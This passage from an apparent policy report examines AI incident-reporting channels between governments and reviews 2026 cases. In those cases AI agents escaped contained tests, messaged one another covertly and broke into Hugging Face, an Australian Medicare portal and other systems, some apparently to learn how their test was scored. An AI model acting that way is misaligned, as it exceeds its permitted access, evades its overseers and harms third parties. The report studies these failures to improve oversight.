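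Neither text specifies what would trigger a warning. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The two governments may also have different events in mind. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). "Misuse" suggests use by criminals and terrorists. Bessent has talked about each government warning the other of serious incidents involving its own models, which would include an AI agent launching an attack without being told to.

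The two governments may soon have a second line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Officials would then need to know which line to use if, for example, an AI agent got into a naval supply system.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, on the eve of the summit, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,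 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Shenzhen talks added political support but few details. Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, now said the two leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he didn't say which. In China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. None of these statements established who would answer an alert about an incident.

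### What the channel could do in a crisis

The best argument for the channel is that it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers who traced the traffic to American servers would have good reason to suspect American intelligence. A quick call from Washington, with the agent's logs, might persuade them otherwise. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading and argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

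The Chinese officials would still have to believe the caller. A government might also say "It was only a test" after a real attack, so the logs would matter more than the call, but handing them over could reveal a good deal about an unreleased American model. The officials would find it easier to believe a caller they already knew. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for "a habit of talking".

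*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, has the most complete design for a warning channel between governments. Their standing dialogue would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. This design would supply most of the missing parts, including follow-up.

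Godek and Elmgren base their design on an agreement under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled a round of these talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Because either side can suspend contact in protest, a channel may be unavailable when it is most needed.

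### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a less ambitious plan, an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October 2026. Norway and Finland had convened the meeting to follow up the Call for Control, and 22 countries and the European Commission took part. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the plan. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it. They would find out what works before considering a wider framework.

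Unlike the reporting laws, Wong's plan would collect reports from the organizations that use frontier models, including reports of near misses that fall below existing reporting thresholds. Governments get most of their information about the safety of these models from the companies that build them, but hospitals, banks and ministries use the models every day and see failures that the developers may miss. If a ministry in Singapore caught an agent copying files it had no reason to copy, a ministry in Helsinki running the same model could check its own records.

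The plan would be better for finding patterns than for raising an alarm. Wong compared it with aviation, where investigators study incidents to improve safety standards, which can take months. The proposal as reported sets no deadline, and a country could join the pilot without staffing it at weekends. Users also see only part of what happened. The Singaporean ministry would know which files the agent copied, but probably not why, because the developer holds the evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

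Participation in Wong's proposed pilot would be voluntary, and any exchange would have to respect security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said after the meeting that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety and security. The two countries gave no timetable in their statement and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. By early December there was no public sign that the pilot had begun, and Singapore had not named any partners. The Paris Call came twelve days after Wong's speech. Its signatories described rapid alert systems as essential but did not undertake to run one, and Singapore was not on the lists of signatories.

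### Routes that already exist

Governments could model AI warning channels on those they already use for cybersecurity. Most countries have a national computer emergency team that warns others about attacks and software flaws. Hundreds of such teams, public and private, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, founded in 1990. They mark messages with a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, which shows how widely recipients may share them. A red message is for the named recipients only, and a green one can go to the wider security community. In 2024, UN members also opened a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents.

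The EU has gone further and requires governments to pass warnings on. Under its cyber security directive, NIS2, organisations in important sectors such as energy and health must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities must inform them without undue delay. For example, if an AI agent got into hospital networks in Lyon and Turin, the Lyon hospital would have to report the intrusion when it found it, and French officials would have to tell Italy. Both duties would apply even if neither hospital knew that the intruder was an AI.

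The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accepts voluntary reports from AI developers and already exchanges warnings with foreign teams. It could forward an AI report to them right away if its leaders wanted it to.

These teams are good at describing an intrusion, with lists of addresses to block and software to update. They have less practice in explaining why a model ignored its instructions, and many AI incidents involve no intrusion. If a model deceived its developer during training, there would be no victim to notify and no software to patch, but another government hosting a laboratory with a similar model would still want to know. Politics also affects the networks. The forum suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules.

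The table compares the AI arrangements with this existing route.

| Part | US-China channel | Singapore's pilot | National cyber security teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incidents", undefined | Categories still to agree; near misses included | Intrusions and software flaws |
| Contact point | None made public | None yet | In most countries, often day and night |
| Deadline | None made public, though Bessent expects prompt warnings | None proposed | Set by law in the EU; otherwise mostly custom |
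| Format | None made public | To be agreed first | Well established for technical data, but not for a model's behaviour |
| Confidentiality | No rules made public | Secure exchange, with details to come | Traffic Light Protocol |
| Follow-up | None made public | Participants would judge the pilot itself | Informal help between teams |

The United States and China may have privately agreed on some of these things, as governments often do with crisis lines. But a developer or power company cannot prepare for a procedure it doesn't know about.

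### Voluntary pilots or a duty to notify

Wong and several specialists on US-China relations favour starting small. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said in EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even this. Some Chinese experts agree. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps such as joint exercises, talks on terminology and communication about incidents. Sedensky reported that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought even a notification mechanism between the two leading AI powers would set a precedent for others.

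A pilot makes practical sense because nobody knows which incidents should trigger a warning. If ten governments fixed a definition by treaty now, it might miss the incidents they care about, as the definitions in three American states already do. A pilot can change its categories quickly and needs no new law.

The case for a duty to report is strongest when the news would embarrass the government reporting it. Voluntary IAEA guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents across borders had existed since January 1985, fifteen months before Chernobyl, yet the Soviet government said nothing. Under a voluntary scheme, well-meaning participants will report plenty of minor failures, but may never report one that would hurt a national champion. Australia, which learned late that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system, could not have relied on a pilot that didn't include the United States.

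Cass-Beggs and Clare come closest to proposing a legal duty for states to notify one another, since a protocol under their proposed framework convention could create one. The Call for Control does not ask for a legal duty. GovAI's recommendations cover a separate duty, that of companies to report to governments, but a duty between states would achieve little without it.

The deadlines for the two duties also need to be coordinated, because the delays add up. If governments copied the health regulations, a state would have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. A developer in California normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a foreign government could wait 18 days from the developer's discovery without anyone breaking a rule. New York's 72-hour deadline would cut this to six days, which is still long enough for an agent that can break into one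 server in a night to break into many more.

A duty would not guarantee honesty, as the ruthenium cloud shows. Its main advantage may be that it lets others demand an answer. WHO could do this with China in January 2020 because China had accepted rules that required a reply, and even a late reply gave other governments information they could use. Under a voluntary pilot, a government that suspected an incident abroad could ask about it, but the other government would not have to answer.

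A narrow duty to warn and a broad pilot scheme would probably work better together than either would alone. Governments could commit to warning any country whose systems an AI agent had entered, and leave near misses to a scheme like Wong's. Officials can recognise such an entry without agreeing on what "serious" means. Aviation has a similar division, with mandatory notification of accidents and voluntary schemes for lesser mistakes. The duty would matter most in the United States and China, but neither government has shown any interest in accepting one.

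## How reporting worked in the incidents of 2026

From the spring of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted on real computer systems outside their tasks. They entered company networks and a government statistics portal, and one filled in forms on a live visa website. No one appears to have been hurt, but the cases tested how quickly the people who need to know about a failure are told.

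The table lists the cases roughly in the order they began. Delays are measured from the first day of the event and shown as a range where only the month is certain. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | Developer's notice to victims or authorities | When the public learned, and from whom | Delay to notice | Delay to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
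| OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki | Spring, for two months | Weeks before 5 September | EU AI Office, date undisclosed | Early September, from researchers and Reuters | – | More than two months |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a software registry | May | – | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | 11 September, from outside researchers | – | 103 to 133 days |
| Anthropic test model on a US State Department site | May and August | – | US government, date undisclosed | By 9 October, from Anthropic | – | 131 to 161 days |
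| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | By 24 September, from the Australian government | 83 days | 97 days |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face and the EU, 20 or 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 11 or 12 days | 7 days, or 12 for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Police, early October | By 9 October, from Anthropic | Two to three months | 70 to 100 days |
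| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | Probably July | – | – | September, after a query from The Wall Street Journal | – | Nearly two months |
| Four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models | Three of them before 30 July | – | European Commission, before the public | Three on 30 July and the fourth by 9 September, from Anthropic | – | – |
| Models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | – | The institute found out in July | – | By 18 September, from the institute | – | – |

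Anthropic was the first to publicly disclose the incidents in its own tests. In the other cases, a victim, researcher, journalist or government tester disclosed the incident first or prompted the company to do so. The table probably makes reporting look faster than it is because it omits incidents that companies have kept to themselves.

### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than the versions it sells. OpenAI intended them to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

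In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the company opened a security incident, repaired the service and restarted the tests. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board. A law requiring companies to report near misses might not have helped much, because the people who would have filed the report did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

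Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, Tom's Hardware reported. On 16 July the company disclosed the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said publicly that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier laboratory, DW reported.

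OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It had not yet realised that its own agents were the attackers. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that both companies were investigating the same event. This sequence comes from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies made the connection partly because Hugging Face had skilled security staff who had already found the stolen credentials, which a small firm might never have noticed.

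OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so most of the 12-day delay came from slow detection. It told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission within about a day of making the connection, well inside the five days that the EU's voluntary code allows for a serious cyber security breach.

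GovAI noted that officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, said the attack did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit may eventually bring out documents, but it came too late to provide a warning in July.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, after consulting the security company CrowdStrike. On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an independent investigation of why the models had behaved as they did. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

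This was the most thorough outside investigation of any case in the table, but it happened because OpenAI allowed it. GovAI describes such investigations as limited and voluntary and thinks their narrow scope left important questions open. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed to matters OpenAI had still not disclosed.

OpenAI admitted that it had not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning during these tests. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also accepted that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

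### The EU's investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent each company a request for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

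The office had not formally opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, although Fischer and Presta wrote in November that it had. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

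The office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, which explains part of the delay. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the attack. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption for testing before release likely puts the attack outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

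Real-world testing is not exempt, but MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. That somewhat strengthens the case for a duty to report, but an internal research model did most of the damage.

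The Commission may be able to act without settling this. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a separate breach from failing to report. Legal experts have questioned that argument too.

### Medicare: 97 days in four parts

The best-documented case is Australia's, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out day by day.

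An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

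The time between the breach and the public announcement divides into four parts:

- at most 54 days until OpenAI recorded the incident, which it had done by 12 August after reviewing billions of past test and training runs
- at least 29 days until it emailed Services Australia on 10 September
- 9 days until the news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute
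- about 5 days until the government made it public.

A strict reporting deadline would have affected only the 29 days after OpenAI noticed that its agent had entered a government server. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour limit, the public might have learned of the incident after about 71 days instead of 97. To save more time, OpenAI would have had to notice the entry sooner.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". OpenAI said a model had found the weakness and used it to read files, and offered a briefing. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday.

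Their caution was reasonable, since such inboxes receive many mistaken reports. But an inbox for software flaws was a poor place to report that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system. The staff who read it were responsible for checking a server, not for deciding whether to tell the prime minister, who did not hear the news for another four days.

Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI apologised. According to Fischer and Presta, it said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish.

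In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to. Australian government agencies then conducted a rapid domestic review. They could examine their own server, but they depended on the information OpenAI offered about what the agent had done.

### Two OpenAI cases that outsiders found

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

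It is hard to establish whether OpenAI met its duty to report this incident to the EU. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, lists the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson said that the company had filed a report but would not say when. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI filed late. The law requires a report "without undue delay", and the public cannot check whether OpenAI complied unless the Commission or OpenAI releases the filing date.

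The facts of the RubyGems case are less clear. Independent security researchers wrote on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

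Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and the company's conduct is consistent with that. OpenAI promptly reported the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already made public. It filed an undated report on the wiki and no report on RubyGems. A narrow reading may be lawful, though, and the agents that posted on an abandoned website did far less damage than those that stole credentials.

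### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Reporting may have been less likely because the laboratory ran the test and Google made the model, so each could have thought the other should report the incident. According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered a company's systems during testing.

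Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth break-in. In all four cases the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

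Anthropic investigated the cases itself and published a long assessment. It concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The company deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering verdict, but nobody outside it had the same access to the logs.

The British institute's case differs from these four because a public body was running the test and published its own report, so no developer had to decide whether to tell the government.

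Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a State Department visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it there, which involved no break-in. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

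The gap between May and August is the most worrying detail, because Anthropic could presumably have prevented the later applications if it had noticed the May ones at the time. Police in Philadelphia criticised the company for a similar delay, as it took roughly two months to find and report the false tip there.

### Whether any government warned another

The public record of these cases contains no warning that one government sent to another through an AI arrangement. Governments may have exchanged private messages, but the Australian timeline begins with a company's email. Australia's institute heard the news nine days after that email, and no other member of the International Network, which includes the American, British and European institutes, appears to have told it sooner.

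Reports to the EU came closest to an international arrangement, because two American companies informed a foreign authority. But these reports went from company to regulator, and OpenAI reported under a European law that the summits did little to shape. Albanese's speech at the UN told other governments about the Medicare breach three months after it happened, when the public also learned of it. The US-China channel and Singapore's proposed pilot came too late for most of these incidents.

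The public databases gave no early warning either. The OECD's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident and five days after Hugging Face did. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Medicare breach, but its editors also work from published reports.

A channel between governments would have made little difference to Australia at first, because probably no government knew about the breach before OpenAI's email. Governments can share only what they know, and in 2026 they learned most of what they knew about incidents from companies, often late.

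But by the end of July, the Commission knew about OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins, and the British institute knew about the events in its own tests. They could have sent other governments technical traces of the agents' activity, such as network addresses. Officials in Canberra might then have searched their logs six weeks before OpenAI wrote to them. A general warning would have added less, since the Hugging Face attack was already in the newspapers.

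### Why the companies waited

OpenAI held back details mainly because it did not yet know enough. In July, while executives elsewhere in the industry demanded more detail, its president, Greg Brockman, said staff were "still really doing full investigation" (Fortune, 2026). A company that publishes too early may blame the wrong party or understate the damage. With thousands of agents and billions of recorded runs, establishing what happened can also take weeks.

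Hugging Face's conduct is a good example of reporting an incident before all the facts are known. In its first notice, the company reported what it knew and said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and on 30 July it corrected its account of which outside parties were involved. As the victim of an attack it could not yet explain, Hugging Face had more to lose than most from announcing early, but readers coped with the corrections.

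An unfinished investigation is a better reason for not publishing than for not telling the victim. After OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, a government server remained open to the same attack for at least a month, and another intruder could have exploited the same weakness. Services Australia did not need to know why the agent had carried out the attack before starting repairs.

OpenAI could report quickly when a custom already existed. By 8 July, three days after opening its internal security incident, it told the supplier of its compromised software about a flaw. Software companies have long expected such notices from one another, and their engineers know how to send them. They had no comparable custom of telling an unrelated party that an agent had been inside its computers.

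Critics also object that companies control the evidence. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from the company responsible for it. OpenAI's August report and METR's investigation later added a good deal of information, but OpenAI chose when to publish and which outsiders to let investigate. The wiki case supports the complaint more strongly. If the employees' account is right, executives there wanted to keep quiet about an event that staff already understood, so an unfinished investigation cannot explain why they wanted silence.

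## Evidence that the commitments changed behaviour

A declaration has had an effect if something happened that would not have happened without it. No one can observe what would have happened without the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, so the answer is always a judgement. It helps to ask whether the change came after the declaration and soon enough for the text to have mattered, whether the people who made the change gave the declaration as a reason, and whether they had already started before anyone signed.

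Ministers save up announcements for summits, so a decision made months earlier may look like a result of the meeting. Governments also like to credit agreements they signed, so their explanations can mislead. It therefore helps to check whether countries or companies that did not sign did the same thing.

### The institutes, the Network and the laws

The AI safety institutes are weaker evidence that the commitments changed behaviour than their opening dates suggest. Britain's grew out of an earlier taskforce. The American government announced its institute on the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it must have decided beforehand. Canada promised the money for its institute in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. The summits probably influenced when governments made these announcements, but the plans already existed.

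China and India created institutes without signing the Seoul Declaration, while Germany and Italy signed it but did not create one. The commitments are more likely to have had an effect in Australia, which joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes before it had an institute of its own. Its membership would have given officials a good argument for funding one.

| Claimed effect | Timing | Stated reason | Already under way? | Likely role of the declarations |
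|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Same week as Bletchley | National programmes | Yes | Small; the summit probably set the date |
| Australia's institute | 18 months after Seoul | Domestic AI policy and international cooperation | No | Plausible, but hard to separate from other causes |
| International Network | Six months after Seoul | Founding text affirms the Seoul statement | Partly; Britain and the US already had an agreement | Large |
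| EU incident reporting | Proposed before any summit | Product safety and fundamental rights | Yes | Small |
| State reporting laws in the US | After Seoul | Domestic disputes and a Californian working group | No | Small for incident reporting; larger for safety frameworks |

The Network is the clearest evidence that the commitments changed behaviour. Its members might have cooperated in pairs without the Seoul text, but it is hard to see why ten of them would otherwise have formed this particular group six months after that text was agreed.

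### What companies promised at Seoul

The best evidence of an effect comes from promises that governments obtained from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their further promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

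Each company was to set this out in a published safety framework. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives the deadline as the next summit, in France in early 2025. The pledge therefore had a deadline and a public document to check for, unlike any of the governments' own clauses on incidents.

The next table sorts the 20 signatories by when they published. It relies mainly on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the evaluation group METR keeps.

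| Published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| January to March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | 7 |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) kept their promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models by the deadline, though xAI had only a draft by then. Counting IBM's summary of its governance practices and Samsung's framework for on-device AI would raise the figure to 70%, but neither is a framework of that kind.

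The Seoul pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that the pledge drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the pledge, so the company may have had the summit in mind.

The other nine companies published after Seoul: two in the first seven months, seven in the three months around the February 2025 deadline, and none in the rest of 2025. The deadline very probably made several of them act, though some might have published eventually without it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would not explain a rush to publish in February, because they did not apply until August 2025 and the EU's code of practice asks companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office.

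Non-signatories offer a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine leading companies, seven of which signed at Seoul. By June 2026, five of the seven signatories had frameworks, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had none. The sample is tiny, though, and companies that would have adopted frameworks anyway may have been more likely to sign.

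Earlier pledges that companies made to the White House suggest that this kind of selection is real. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies, which had signed the pledges in three groups, and found that earlier signatories generally did better. They also had more time to comply, but every company in the first two groups had at least 15 months, so the researchers suspected that the pledges were a closer fit with the first group's existing practices.

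Trackers have disagreed even on whether a company has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded a published framework for Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI. A month later, METR listed the company as having none, as did the institute's next index. The institute had also rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented" based on xAI's own survey answers, but lowered the rating to "in progress" when xAI didn't return the next survey.

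### What the frameworks are worth

A company could keep the Seoul promise by publishing a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how strong the twelve published frameworks were by scoring them from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and were grouped into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic, for example, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an overall score of 34%.

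That was the highest score. OpenAI came second with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could have scored far higher without developing new practices. No company had a proper process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

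The researchers say low scores may be natural for such a young field. Aviation, by comparison, had decades to develop its methods. They graded only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a well-written framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score.

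The Future of Life Institute instead had a panel of experts award letter grades. In July 2026, the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. It also drew on SaferAI's criteria and evidence for this part of its index, so the low marks in the two studies are not fully independent.

### Promises that weakened

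The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is the part of the pledge most likely to prevent harm, and several companies have softened it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic removed its commitment in February 2026 and explained its reasons at length. Other companies made changes that outsiders had to find by comparing versions of their policies.

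Stelling and colleagues made that comparison for two companies. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". The company also allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, published in August, it changed this to "we may notify" and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds. The researchers can't show that xAI removed the thresholds for this reason, but the thresholds did not stop it from releasing the model.

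Measuring risk against competitors can also let standards fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to be 5% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, the risk is about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) what it was at the start, although each increase looked small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that a fixed limit would hold back careful companies while others went ahead. This is a fair objection to a company adopting a limit alone, and it is why an international agreement is desirable.

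The frameworks contain little on incidents. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 25% or less for commitments to share information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% because they specified what they would share and with whom, while OpenAI scored 10%. The month before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in its survey response for the 2026 index that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

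The companies that do have reporting procedures adopted them more because of the law than because of the pledge. Anthropic's procedure for classifying incidents and notifying authorities refers to California's law and the EU's AI Act. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral to notify governments.

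Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared information in all three categories, but it did not say how often or what anyone did as a result.

### The Hiroshima code and its yearly reports

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Unlike the summit declarations, the code has a standard reporting form. The OECD has run the reporting since February 2025 and publishes the completed forms.

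The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced that 19 organisations had filed reports in the first round, in April 2025. The total had risen to 25 by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy centre CAIDP. The 25 include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not Meta, xAI or Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries.

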